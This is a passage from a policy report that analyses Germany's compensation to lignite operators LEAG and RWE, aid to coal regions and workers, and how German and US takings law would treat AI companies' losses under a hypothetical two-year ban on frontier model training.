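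But the formula still estimates events that never happened, and some of its simplifications favour LEAG. Fixed costs are the clearest example. Staff cost the same whether a plant runs for 2,000 hours or 6,000, but the formula deducts fixed costs per MWh, so the deduction shrinks when the unit would have run less. If the unit in the example had run for 2,250 hours instead of 4,500, the formula would deduct €49 million instead of €97 million, and LEAG would receive about €30 million. If the real fixed costs had stayed at €97 million, the unit would have lost about €19 million. The error works against LEAG when a unit would have run for more hours than the contract allowed for.

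The closures also affect the prices in the formula. When cheap lignite plants leave the market, more expensive plants set the power price more often. Fewer lignite plants also need fewer carbon permits, which pushes the permit price down. Both effects raise the calculated profit above what LEAG would have earned if all its plants had kept running. The size of these effects depends on how much other capacity Germany builds by then.

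LEAG also has some influence over the figures from its last three years of operation. If it runs a unit only when prices are high, it raises the average price it receives and therefore its later claim. The regulator can investigate the figures, but running a plant when it is most profitable is normal business practice.

The formula does not apply to any unit that LEAG chooses to close before the legal date. This makes sense as compensation, since an owner who closes voluntarily has lost nothing through the state's order. But it also gives LEAG a reason to keep a loss-making unit running until that date. Suppose a unit would lose €10 million a year in its last two years, and LEAG sees an even chance of claiming €60 million afterwards. Closing two years early would save €20 million but give up a claim worth €30 million on average, so LEAG would keep the unit running.

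### Briquettes and coal dust

LEAG also processes lignite into briquettes and dust, which it sells as fuel. Annex B covers the profits it loses on this business:

E = PBKS × BKS + PBKB × BKB − RBK × (PRBK × Infl × Hu + PRHB) − (CBKS × BKSCO2 + CBKB × BKBCO2) × EUA − VEFIX

The first two terms are the revenue from dust and briquettes, each calculated as price times tonnes. RBK is the raw lignite needed to make them. To get its cost per tonne, the formula takes the €1.97 per MWh used in Annex A, adjusts it for inflation, multiplies it by the heat in a tonne (Hu) and adds the cost of other supplies (PRHB). The next term is the carbon cost, which is the tonnes that need permits times their CO2 content times the permit price. VEFIX is the fixed cost that LEAG saves when it stops production.

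The formula uses LEAG's average sales, prices and costs from 2028 to 2030, which auditors must certify. The regulator applies it once, in 2031, to cover 2031 to 2033. Only the carbon price differs between those years, and the formula takes each year's price from trading in 2030.

Suppose that LEAG's sales are €134 million a year, raw lignite and supplies cost €21 million, the avoidable fixed costs are €20 million, and customers' emissions require permits for 1.4 million tonnes. That leaves €93 million to pay for permits. If the permit price is €60 a tonne in 2031, the permits cost €84 million and the calculated profit is €9 million. If the price rises to €70 in 2032, the calculation gives a loss of €5 million, so there is no payment. At €65 in 2033 the profit would be €2 million, but the formula first deducts the previous year's loss, so LEAG again receives nothing. Over the three years it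 gets €9 million.

LEAG loses this claim entirely if the Welzow-Süd mine closes for good before the end of 2030.

### The yearly cap and the regulator's part

Under the old law LEAG would have received 15 equal instalments of about €91.5 million from 2025 to 2039. The new law caps yearly payments at that amount from 2029 to 2039, to keep federal spending roughly on the planned schedule.

Any unused part of one year's cap is added to the next year's. If the formulas give nothing in 2030 and 2031, LEAG can receive up to about €275 million in 2032. If they give €150 million in 2030, LEAG receives €91.5 million that year and the other €58.5 million in later years that have room under the cap. In 2029 the last guaranteed instalment takes up almost the whole limit, leaving about €47,000 for lost profits. The yearly cap ends after 2039, and all payments end in 2042 or when the total reaches €1.75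 billion.

The state pays no interest, so later payments are worth less. At the 7.5% discount rate from the RWE calculation, the guaranteed €834 million was worth about €775 million at the end of 2025. The full €1.75 billion, if paid in even instalments up to 2039, would be worth about €1.25 billion. LEAG receives only the guaranteed part if the power market is bad, and at most some €470 million more in present value if it is good.

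The Bundesnetzagentur sets each year's amount. LEAG must send it a report with evidence by 30 June, and the regulator has two months to decide once it has all the documents and answers it asked for. It can hire outside experts and question LEAG's staff. The government expects the work to need four extra posts from 2027, costing €0.6 million a year, and an initial expert report costing €0.8 million. The total up to 2042 is about €10 million, or 1% of the money at stake, so avoiding the need to agree on a forecast costs little.

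### The money for restoring the mines

When LEAG stops mining, it has to secure the slopes, manage the water and make the land usable again. If the mining company runs out of money, the state will in practice have to do the work. Critics fear this could happen because LEAG's owners have been restructuring the group, which could separate its profitable businesses from the company responsible for the clean-up.

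The government and LEAG address this mainly through the two special-purpose companies, one for Brandenburg and one for Saxony, which hold the savings for the mines. The state's instalments go to them and not to LEAG's power company, and LEAG can withdraw money in only three situations:

1. It has completed a year's planned restoration work. It can then recover what it spent, as long as enough remains for all the work still to do.
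2. The savings exceed the expected costs by more than 10%. It can withdraw the excess, up to a total of €102 million in Brandenburg and €110 million in Saxony, plus interest.
3. It paid in its own money in case the profit-dependent compensation failed to arrive, and the state then paid after all. It can take out the same amount, if the 10% margin remains.

The state mining authority must approve each withdrawal. If the remaining work in one state would cost €1 billion and the company there holds €1.15 billion, LEAG can withdraw €50 million under the second rule.

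LEAG's original guarantees could be read as applying only on the day it signed. Under the amended contract, they run from 10 February 2021 until the contract ends, so they also bind LEAG while its owners reorganise it. Anyone who buys an indirect majority stake in LEAG must take over the contract's duties or give the same waiver as the present owners.

These rules protect the savings well, but they protect the public only if the savings are large enough. LEAG and the two states agree on the expected cost each year. LEAG's own auditor values the savings, and the mining authorities then confirm that value. Flooding and stabilising a mine takes decades, so costs could easily exceed an estimate by more than 10%.

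The state also can't simply turn to the owners for the difference. EP Energy Transition, LEAG's new parent company, joins the contract in place of two earlier shareholders. But the investors above it state that their declaration does not make them liable for LEAG's duties. The government could have demanded a guarantee from them in return for the compensation.

The government also gave up some leverage over timing. It can normally suspend payments if LEAG breaks its guarantees, but it agreed not to do so merely because LEAG's separate agreements with Brandenburg and Saxony still lacked the withdrawal rules at the end of 2025, when the first payment was due.

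### RWE's dates move, but its payment does not

RWE's compensation, by contrast, was already fixed when its closure dates changed. In October 2022, when gas was short after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, RWE agreed to close its three newest units, Niederaußem K and Neurath F and G, in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. In exchange, the government let two older units, Neurath D and E, run until March 2024 instead of the end of 2022.

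RWE's payment stayed at €2.6 billion, although it gave up almost nine years of production at its most modern plants. This suggests that neither side expected those plants to earn much in the 2030s, which fits the calculation that Germany later submitted. RWE also gained 15 months of extra output from the two older units while power prices were high, with no cut in its compensation.

The change also needed the European Commission's approval. Germany notified the Commission of it in December 2022, together with a revised method for calculating RWE's lost profits, and in March 2023 the Commission extended its investigation to cover it, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure* (2023). The Commission gave its approval nine months later.

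LEAG's contract would make such a deal harder. RWE's payment did not depend on how long its units ran, so it could bring the date forward without losing compensation. If LEAG decided on its own to leave coal in 2030, it would lose its claim to compensation for every unit that the law allows to run longer. The government that took office in 2021 wanted the whole country to leave coal by 2030, as DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023) reports, but LEAG's dates never moved.

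If the government uses its right to bring LEAG's later closures forward, the formula applies from the new date. If the last closures were at the end of 2035, LEAG could claim for five years instead of four. The state might then pay more than it otherwise would have, up to a maximum of €1.75 billion.

### The reserve and a slower exit

The agreement with RWE gave the government until August 2026 to decide whether to put the three units into an emergency reserve after March 2030, until the end of 2033 at the latest. A reserve unit cannot sell power on the market, so RWE would earn nothing from it without a separate payment. A lignite reserve is also expensive because the mine has to stay open, with staff and machines, even if the unit hardly ever runs. Closing the units outright would avoid these costs, but Germany would then need other plants for windless winter days.

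This is also the main issue in the wider debate over the pace of the coal exit. Clean Energy Wire reported in November 2025 that western Germany was expected to finish its exit by 2030, while the east was moving more slowly. In the committee debate that month, the far-right AfD argued that Germany would not have to burn gas for electricity if it used coal and nuclear power. Roughly 5 gigawatts of the coal capacity on the market in July 2026 must still leave the market to meet the closure law's cap for April 2030.

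If parliament slowed the exit, the two lignite contracts would work differently. RWE would keep its full €2.6 billion even if its three units ran past March 2030, and it would also earn money from the power they sold. The Commission approved the aid for closures on the agreed dates, so Germany would probably have to seek approval again.

A delay would reduce LEAG's claim without new negotiation. The five years would start later, but the 2042 end date would stay the same. If its last units closed at the end of 2040, only two years would count. If they ran until the end of 2042, LEAG would receive nothing for those units' lost profits.

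## Aid for coal regions and workers

As part of its coal exit, Germany has set aside more than nine times as much money for the regions that mine and burn coal as RWE and LEAG can receive. Most of the regional money goes into transport and research, and a separate allowance supports older workers who lose their jobs.

### How the regional money works

The regional aid comes from the Structural Strengthening Act for Coal Regions, which parliament passed in 2020 together with the closure law. Its main part is an investment law that took effect on 14 August 2020. According to a federal government progress report (Bundesregierung, 2025), up to €41.09 billion is available until 2038. The three lignite districts can receive €40 billion of this, and the other €1.09 billion is for hard-coal sites with weak local economies and for the former lignite area around Helmstedt in Lower Saxony.

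State governments choose and run projects worth up to €15.09 billion, and federal ministries do the same for up to €26 billion. The law, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the justice ministry), divides the lignite money by fixed percentages. Revierwende (2025), a trade-union project in the coal regions, converted the percentages into euros. The last column of the table comes from *Gutachten zu Kohlemilliarden* (2025) by IWH, an economic research institute in Halle that evaluates the programme for the economics ministry together with RWI, an institute in Essen.

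| District | Share | Ceiling | Approved by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lusatia (Brandenburg and Saxony) | 43% | €17.2 billion | €9.7 billion |
| Rhineland (North Rhine-Westphalia) | 37% | €14.8 billion | €5.5 billion |
| Central German district (Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt) | 20% | €8.0 billion | €4.9 billion |

The approved sums leave out new federal offices, administration, money from an EU fund and an early emergency programme.

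A project run by a state has to fit one of nine fields, which include local transport, broadband, tourism, research, nature conservation and business infrastructure such as industrial estates. A federal office checks each project before the state can go ahead. The states must also pay at least 10% of the cost, according to the 2019 bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag. A committee of federal and state officials has to approve every federal project unanimously.

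For the law's first four years, a town could use the money to prepare an industrial estate, but nobody could use it to help a company build a factory there. The government did not allow direct investment aid to companies until August 2024, when it did so through STARK, a programme that otherwise pays mainly for staff, planning and training. It expects the change to lead to about €1 billion of investment in energy transition technologies.

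The federal government also promised to create 5,000 additional jobs in its own agencies in the coal regions by the end of 2028. Some of these are in Cottbus, where the network regulator is expanding its branch office. The government controls this part of the programme most directly, because it doesn't depend on a company deciding to move.

The EU's Just Transition Fund supports regions that are giving up fossil fuels. Germany's share is about €2.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. The states decide how to spend this money, but the federal government counts at least part of it towards what it has promised the coal regions, so adding it to the €41.09 billion would count some money twice.

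### Billions approved, little paid

By the end of 2024 the authorities had committed €24.8 billion, about 60% of the budget, to specific projects and had paid out €2.2 billion, or 5.5%. If the budget had been spread evenly from 2020 to 2038, about €10.8 billion would have been available by the end of 2024, according to *Kohleausstiegsförderung* (Holtemöller, Schmidt and Titze, 2025), a summary of the official evaluation. The regions had received roughly a fifth of that.

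Payments are speeding up. The total paid out rose from €659 million at the end of 2022 to €1.6 billion by the middle of 2024 and €2.2 billion six months later. The latest rate is about €1.2 billion a year. To use the whole budget by 2038, the authorities would have to pay out about €2.8 billion a year from 2025, more than twice the current rate.

Long preparation explains much of the delay. By the end of 2024 the federal government had confirmed 395 state-run projects in the lignite districts, worth €7 billion. The states had started 225 of them, worth €2.6 billion, and finished 16, worth €18 million. Rail projects are taking even longer. The Green politician Paula Piechotta pointed out in dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Kaum Schienenausbau in Kohleregionen* (2026) that only one of 29, the station at Bitterfeld, was complete in early 2026. The line from Berlin to Görlitz has a budget of about €1.64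 billion and no completion date. Piechotta fears that rising building costs will use up money meant for more track.

The states have also moved at very different speeds. Saxony-Anhalt had confirmed projects worth 234% of its budget for the first funding period, which ends in December 2026, so it will have to postpone or drop many of them. North Rhine-Westphalia had started projects worth only 19% of its budget. The federal and state governments have since agreed that the states can settle a project's bills up to three years after a funding period ends, provided the project has begun by then. Berger reports in *Bund ändert Förderrichtlinien fürs Rheinische Revier* that the looser rules give North Rhine-Westphalia more time to find investors for its €5.18 billion.

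Transport and research dominate the approved projects:

| Use | Approved by the end of 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | €7.65 billion | 37% |
| Transport links | €7.59 billion | 37% |
| Sites for businesses | €1.59 billion | 8% |
| Health | €1.45 billion | 7% |
| Education | €1.20 billion | 6% |
| Culture, climate, community projects | €0.97 billion | 5% |

Two new research centres, one for astrophysics in Görlitz and one for chemistry in Delitzsch and Merseburg, will receive €2.5 billion between them. The money also pays for a new medical university in Cottbus. These institutions have little to do with coal, and lignite miners are unlikely to get research jobs there. The government hopes that research will attract companies and younger people, who will need builders, technicians and shops. That could work, but it takes far longer than closing a power plant.

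### The allowance for older workers

People who lose their jobs need income before a new local economy develops, which may take until 2038, so the closure law created an adjustment allowance, the *Anpassungsgeld*. It covers people who work in lignite mines or in power stations that burn lignite or hard coal. Workers qualify if they are at least 58 and lose their job because of the coal exit. The state then pays them for up to five years, until they can draw a pension. The federal government planned to spend up to about €4.8 billion on the scheme over its lifetime, slightly more than the maximum compensation for RWE and LEAG combined.

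The authorities approved 3,575 applications from 2021 to the end of October 2026, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg* (2026). If each recipient drew an assumed €25,000 a year for the full five years, the approved applications would cost about €450 million, less than a tenth of the planned total. This doesn't show that the government planned too much, because most of the closures are still to come.

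The scheme's weak point may be its link to the closures. *Soziale Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg* (Böttger, Wissler et al., 2026), a question to the government from members of the Left party, quotes the Coal Commission's estimate that about 80% of a mine's costs are fixed. If a mine with costs of €100 million a year sells half as much coal, its costs fall only to €90 million, and each tonne costs 80% more to dig. By reducing coal sales, high carbon prices can therefore push a mining company to cut staff years before its legal closing date. The Left party members asked the government how lower use of the plants affects the conditions of the allowance.

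A worker who starts drawing the allowance at 58 runs out of it at 63, so it lasts until retirement only if a pension starts then. If the government abolished the early pension for people with 45 years of contributions, some recipients could face a period with neither the allowance nor a pension. The closure law requires the government to review whether the coal exit is socially acceptable, and Böttger and colleagues point out that the government missed the deadlines in August 2022 and August 2026.

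Workers under 58 get nothing from the allowance. LEAG's compensation covers part of the income its staff lose when they change jobs. Otherwise, younger workers depend on finding new work, ideally in the region.

### What the evaluations found

The investment law requires the economics ministry to have the programme evaluated every two years, starting in 2023, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Bericht über die Evaluierung des Investitionsgesetzes Kohleregionen* (2023). IWH and RWI are responsible for the evaluation from 2022 to 2026. They collect data on individual projects, track wages, unemployment and tax revenue in the funded counties, and compare those figures with the rest of Germany. They also run case studies in the Rhineland and use an economic model to estimate the effects of the coal exit without any aid.

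Results in the coal regions up to the end of 2024 are mixed. Economic output and wages grew faster than average in Brandenburg's part of Lusatia and in the Saxon part of the Central German district. Saxony's part of Lusatia did worse, especially on jobs. Unemployment has risen in all the districts since 2019, manufacturing has shrunk, and young adults are still moving away.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the aid, because a region may have grown thanks to the aid or because Leipzig was growing anyway. IWH found no measurable effects yet, apart from a few well-advanced projects, and expects it to take years before any show up in statistics. This is unsurprising, since only 5.5% of the money has been paid out. Nobody can yet use the German programme as evidence that this kind of aid works.

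Torsten Schmidt of RWI nevertheless considers the aid well designed, because studies elsewhere usually find that transport links and research raise growth and employment. That is a reasonable general expectation, but the evaluators themselves stress that the coal regions have an unusual problem. Their working-age population is falling, above all in Lusatia and parts of the Central German district. A research lab for synthetic fuels in Lusatia had 33 employees in May 2025 and was supposed to have about 61, which the federal government blames on a shortage of suitable workers. A new institute does little for a region if it cannot fill its posts or fills them by hiring from local firms.

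The evaluators therefore want more money for schools, training, early childhood education and skilled immigration. Only 6% of the money approved so far is for education.

Another doubt is whether the money goes to the right places. The city of Cottbus, Görlitz, Düren, Aachen and northern Saxony hold about 57% of all approved funding. Holtemöller and colleagues defend this, arguing that it makes no sense to spread the money evenly and that it should go where it has the greatest effect. But they also describe the programme as largely driven by demand, so money goes to places that apply and can manage large projects. Those places may have the best prospects or simply more planning staff, and a small mining town that loses its main employer may have neither.

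In April 2026 IWH opened a public database of the spending (*Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden*, 2026). Outsiders could now check more than before, but the first figures were for the end of 2024 and so were more than a year old.

### Measured loss or political bargain?

The government at least had to present a calculation of the plant owners' lost profits, but the regional aid has no such basis. The Coal Commission proposed €2 billion a year for 20 years, with €1.3 billion for federal projects and €0.7 billion for the states. These add up to exactly the €26 billion and €14 billion in the law.

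In *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie*, a statement for a parliamentary hearing, the economist Joachim Ragnitz (2019) recalled that the government had promised the regions extensive help and then wrote a bill to carry out the promise. The commission, which included state governments and trade unions, had adopted its final report with only one vote against. Such broad agreement is hard to imagine without the money for the regions.

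The official estimate of the damage came later. Holtemöller and colleagues summarise a model that compares each district's economy with and without the coal exit, leaving out all aid. It counts the lignite companies and their suppliers. Dividing the aid by the modelled loss shows how generous the shares are:

| District | Loss of yearly economic output | Aid per percentage point lost |
|---|---|---|
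| Lusatia | 2.3% | €7.5 billion |
| Rhineland | 1.4% | €10.6 billion |
| Central German district | 0.5% | €16 billion |

These amounts are not directly comparable, because one percent of a large economy is more money than one percent of a small one. The three regions would receive the same aid per euro of expected loss if the Central German economy were 2.1 times the size of Lusatia's and the Rhineland's were 1.4 times the size of Lusatia's. The Central German economy may be close to that size, since the district includes Leipzig and Halle. The Rhineland's economy is probably more than twice the size of Lusatia's, and if so, the Rhineland receives noticeably less aid per euro of expected loss than either eastern district.

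The hard-coal sites are the clearest case of aid being available without a measured loss. In the model, the coal exit has almost no effect on their economies, yet they and Helmstedt can receive €1.09 billion. By the end of 2024, the Saarland had not submitted any projects of its own for confirmation.

Critics also think the government drew the districts too widely. iwd, a publication of the employer-funded German Economic Institute, notes that the Lusatian district includes Berlin's new airport, whose surroundings hardly need coal aid. In a report for the liberal FDP, the institute suggested special economic zones of four counties in each district, with lower business taxes and lighter regulation, funded from the same €40 billion. This would have put the money closer to the mines, but fewer politicians would have had a reason to support the coal exit, which may be why parliament chose larger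 districts.

Still, the total is less arbitrary than its origin suggests. If Lusatia's economy produces about €35 billion a year, which is a rough assumption, a 2.3% loss is about €800 million a year. The €17.2 billion for Lusatia would then replace about 21 years of lost output, close to the 20 years the commission had in mind.

But the law is meant to reduce economic inequality, strengthen growth and secure jobs, not to replace lost output. The evaluators expect Lusatia to face serious difficulties even without the coal exit, so some of the money deals with problems that the closures did not cause. A new railway line doesn't have to pass the State aid test that the payments to owners did, so politicians had far more freedom to set the amount of regional aid.

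### Aid per job

When the Coal Commission met, about 20,000 people worked in Germany's lignite mines and lignite power stations. The €40 billion for the lignite districts comes to about €2 million per job, and the €4.35 billion for the owners comes to about €220,000 per job.

The figure of €2 million is the aid divided by 20,000 jobs, not a payment to each worker or the cost of creating a job. Including suppliers and local businesses that depend on miners' wages raises the estimate to about 60,000 jobs and lowers the aid to about €670,000 per job. Many of the 20,000 workers would have retired before their plant closed, and others would have lost their jobs to rising carbon prices even without a closure law. Counting only the jobs that the law itself destroyed would put the aid per job well above €2 million.

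The €40 billion is also a ceiling, and inflation will reduce what it can buy by 2038. The aid that had arrived by the end of 2024 came to only about €110,000 per job. The roads and universities will serve everyone in the districts, most of whom never worked in coal.

Germany has promised about €51 billion for the coal exit, counting the lignite contracts, the hard-coal auctions, the adjustment allowance and the regional aid. Around four-fifths of that is for coal regions, and the owners and the older workers each get about a tenth. RWE can sue if the government withholds an instalment, but a mining town has no such claim to a particular project. In Brandenburg, several local projects were dropped after the federal government had confirmed them, because the state government no longer pursued them.

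### Why nuclear towns were left out

The investment law covers only coal regions, so the towns around Germany's reactors receive nothing from it. The nuclear settlement of 2021 paid only the four companies.

There are practical reasons for treating coal and nuclear closures differently. Fewer local jobs depend on a reactor because it has no mine beside it, and dismantling it provides work for many years after it stops producing power. The reactors were also scattered across the country, whereas lignite shaped the economy of whole districts.

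These reasons do not explain everything, because hard-coal plants are also scattered and have no mine next door, yet some of their towns receive aid. How the decisions were made probably mattered more. The government negotiated the nuclear exit with the operators, whereas the coal exit came out of a commission in which the states and unions had a say, and they asked for money before agreeing to a date. The nuclear towns also could not win compensation in court, because a town that loses jobs and business tax revenue has no property right in someone else's reactor.

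## Applying the German tests to an AI company's losses

Suppose a government forbids frontier AI training for two years but lets companies keep running the models they already have. Companies that bought chips and data centres expecting training to stay legal would ask for compensation, much as RWE and Vattenfall did.

No court has ruled on such a ban. The application of the German tests to an AI company below is this report's own analysis. It also covers US law because most companies that train frontier models are American.

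### Sorting the losses

| Loss | Probable result under the German tests |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres in use | The state may owe something for the drop in earnings between training and the next best use |
| Hardware and power on order | The same, if the company ordered before the government gave warning |
| Profits from models not yet built | Nothing |
| Money spent because the law encouraged it | A claim for whatever the company cannot recover |

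The German constitution protects the use of a plant as well as its ownership. The company would still own its chips and buildings after the ban, and nobody else would acquire them, so the ban would not be expropriation. The chips and buildings would also keep most of their usefulness. A reactor can only make nuclear power, but chips that train models can also run them for customers. The company could also rent the chips to scientists or use them to train smaller models that the ban allows. Owners of hard-coal plants who won an auction could similarly convert the plant to another fuel.

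An AI company's weakest claim is for future profits. The German Federal Constitutional Court held that property rights do not guarantee companies laws that keep their market opportunities favourable. The nuclear operators received nothing for the extra output that parliament had granted them by statute in 2010, and AI companies have no comparable grant for their future models. Future models would also be harder to value, because officials could use power prices to value Vattenfall's missing output, but an untrained model has no price.

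The use of a cluster (a large number of AI chips linked together in a data centre) is harder to separate from future profit. A company that rents its cluster to others for training can prove its lost rent with contracts, but one that trains its own models earns nothing until a model sells. The second company's claim for lost training is therefore largely a claim for profits from an unbuilt model, which a German court would probably refuse. If so, the owners of rented data centres could have better claims than the AI companies that use them.

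Responsibility for the danger, which was a major factor in the German test, could also count against AI companies. If a government stopped AI training because one company's model had caused serious harm, that company would have a poor claim to compensation, while its competitors would have a somewhat better one.

German law also expects parliament to soften a ban before paying compensation for it. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the company is halfway through when the ban begins. Stopping would waste up to $500 million, because a half-trained model will be out of date in two years. Letting the company finish would cost the public no money, but it would add another frontier model, which the ban is meant to prevent. A competitor that finished its run a week earlier would lose nothing, and the government would have to justify that difference, which Germany failed to do for the Krümmel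 reactor.

### One cluster for two years

A hypothetical company paid $10 billion for a cluster a year ago and is writing off the cost over five years, which leaves a book value of $8 billion. The company earns $3.5 billion a year from the cluster after running costs while it can train models there, and would earn $2.5 billion if it only ran existing models.

| | Cluster runs existing models | Cluster stands idle |
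|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings per year | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Net present value of two years' loss at 7.5% | $1.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Fall in book value over two years | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

The company loses three and a half times as much on the idle cluster as on the working one, but it could hardly claim that amount if it chose to leave the chips idle. Vattenfall had to use as much of Krümmel's electricity volume as it could in other reactors before the state paid for the rest.

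The chips' book value is a poor guide to the loss from a ban, because it falls by $4 billion whether a ban idles them or they keep running.

The fall in book value also depends on how long the company expects its chips to last, which companies disagree about. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the write-off period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The example cluster would lose $6.7 billion of book value during the ban with a three-year period, but $3.3 billion with a six-year period. A government that paid for the fall in book value could therefore pay twice as much for the same ban because of an accounting choice.

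The real working life of the chips does affect the loss. If newer chips would have halved the extra earnings from training in the second year, the loss would be about $1.4 billion instead of $1.8 billion. Chips also age while idle. Under the 2002 law, a nuclear operator could stop a reactor for repairs and generate its remaining electricity allowance later, but a company that stops training for two years uses up half of the four years its cluster has left.

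A company's loss on chips it has ordered can be much smaller than their price. Say the company has ordered another $4 billion of the same chips, which arrive as the ban begins, and would pay a 20% fee to cancel. Cancelling would cost $800 million plus all the profit the chips would have made over their lives. If the company accepts the chips and runs existing models on them, it loses about $700 million compared with having no ban, or less than a fifth of the order's price.

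Power contracts are similar. A company that keeps its chips running still needs the electricity. If it shuts them down, it can resell the power and lose only the difference between the contract price and the resale price.

### When every company switches at once

The $1.8 billion figure depends on customers paying as much as before to use existing models. That is plausible if only one company switches from training to running models. A ban on all companies would move a large amount of computing power to running models within weeks, and the price would fall.

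Suppose the $2.5 billion in the example is $3 billion in sales less $0.5 billion in running costs. The last column compares the loss with the net present value of what the cluster would have earned over its remaining four years, about $11.7 billion.

| Fall in the price of running models | Yearly earnings during the ban | Loss over two years | Share of remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 15% |
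| 25% | $1.75 billion | $3.1 billion | 27% |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion | 38% |
| 75% | $0.25 billion | $5.8 billion | 50% |
| More than 83% | Nothing, so the owner switches it off | $6.3 billion | 54% |

How far the price falls depends on how much computing companies had used for training and how much more customers buy when the price drops. If companies had used half their computing for training, the ban would double the amount available for existing models. If customers buy twice as much when the price halves, the loss is $4.5 billion, two and a half times what one company would lose by switching alone.

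A ban also supports the prices of existing models. Companies normally have to cut the price of an old model when a rival releases a better one, and for two years no better one would appear. The company with the strongest existing model might lose very little, or even gain, while one that was about to overtake it would lose most.

The state may not have to pay for a price fall. A price that drops because rivals have more to sell looks like a lost market opportunity, which German property law generally does not protect. Excluding that loss would take $2.7 billion off the $4.5 billion. The companies could answer that the judges in the nuclear case did not expect owners to sell their volumes in a buyers' market, but Vattenfall and RWE were relying on a specific promise from 2002. Without such a promise, the government has the stronger argument.

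Part of the lost revenue also goes to customers, who get cheaper AI. Compensating the companies in full would make taxpayers fund that discount.

### Could companies expect to keep training?

Money spent in reliance on the law is the strongest item in the German list, but only if the company could reasonably expect the law to stay as it was. AI companies have weakened their own claim to that expectation. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it feared misuse, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. The company had claimed that the model could find severe security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training for weeks, and no government compensated them. A company that warns the public about its own products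 and stops work on them unprompted will struggle to argue that it could not have expected a ban.

The US government has also shown that it will intervene. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but said that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair process set out in law (quoted in Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*). The government later lifted the order, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The order dealt with the use of finished models, so it was at most a weak warning that the government might restrict training.

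The companies could respond that pausing for a few weeks and choosing when to restart is very different from accepting a two-year ban. They could also point out that Vattenfall won its case although the Krümmel reactor had been offline for years. Voluntary pauses would still reduce the amount of a claim. If a company would have stopped training for three of the 24 months anyway, its loss would fall by roughly an eighth.

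The companies could also cite official promises not to restrain AI, as the nuclear operators cited the 2010 extension. In the German case only parliament's vote counted, so a president's speech in favour of AI would count for very little.

The United States came closest to a legal promise in a provision of the 2025 budget bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it before the bill passed. Even if it had become law, Congress could still have banned training, because the provision restricted only the states.

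A company would have a stronger claim if the government had promised not to restrict training. Suppose Congress votes in January to leave training unrestricted for ten years, a company then spends $2 billion on equipment it needs only for training, and the government announces a ban in June. If the company can recover $1.2 billion by reselling the equipment, the German test supports a claim for up to $800 million, but not for ten years of profits.

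The German judges noted that introducing a bill can be enough to undermine trust in the existing law, so a company that keeps ordering chips after a government has proposed a ban has a weaker claim to compensation for those orders. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. One senator's bill about buildings is a much weaker warning than a government's bill about training, but it makes it a little harder for companies to claim that nobody saw restrictions coming.

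### The gold mines that Washington closed

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A rule that only restricts what owners may do with their property can sometimes count as a taking too.

The American case most like a training ban is the closure of gold mines during the Second World War. On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the war economy, ordered the mines to close because copper and other essential mines were short of machinery and skilled miners. Owners had a week to stop developing new ore and 60 days to stop almost everything except maintenance. The Board exempted small mines and heard appeals from owners in hardship. It revoked the order on 30 June 1945, after almost 33 months.

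Six mining companies won in the Court of Claims and then lost in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). The justices noted that the government had never occupied the mines, used their equipment or needed the gold. This reasoning is close to the German rule that a state expropriates only when somebody acquires the property. The justices also said that losing the most profitable use of property does not necessarily entitle an owner to compensation. The War Production Board's order closing the gold mines had not worked very well, since few gold miners moved to the mines that needed them, but the justices thought it enough that the Board had made a reasoned decision.

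The result was different when the US government took over a business. In 1943 it seized and ran a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the US Supreme Court treated this as a taking. The owner recovered only the part of the operating loss that came from the government's own management, mainly a wage increase. A government that stopped AI training and then used the idle clusters for its own research would probably have to pay for them in both Germany and the United States. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) similarly describes Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of major AI firms as plain confiscation.

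The gold mine case also shows that a company may have to prove that a government order caused its losses. Three other companies had already lost in the Court of Claims because they could not show that they would have kept mining without the order. Earlier wartime rules had cut off their supplies. An AI company waiting for a power connection would have the same difficulty, since it could not have trained a model without electricity for its chips.

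The ruling is less helpful to a government in peacetime, because the justices relied heavily on the war, and a temporary loss of income seemed insignificant by comparison. A government would have to show that the danger from AI is comparable to war, or win under the ordinary rules.

Congress could have paid the mine owners without a court order. Bills to compensate them failed repeatedly from 1945, and in 1952 Congress only allowed them to sue after the deadline had passed. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who dissented, thought the wording of that law could equally mean that Congress accepted a duty to pay. The government estimated that compensation could cost $30 million to $60 million.

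### Temporary bans on building

The main peacetime case on temporary bans is about land. A regional agency could not finish its plan to protect Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, on time, so it banned building on some of the land for a total of 32 months while it worked on the plan. The owners sued, arguing that they had lost all use of their land in that period. Under a 1992 Supreme Court ruling, a regulation that destroys the whole economic value of land is automatically a taking.

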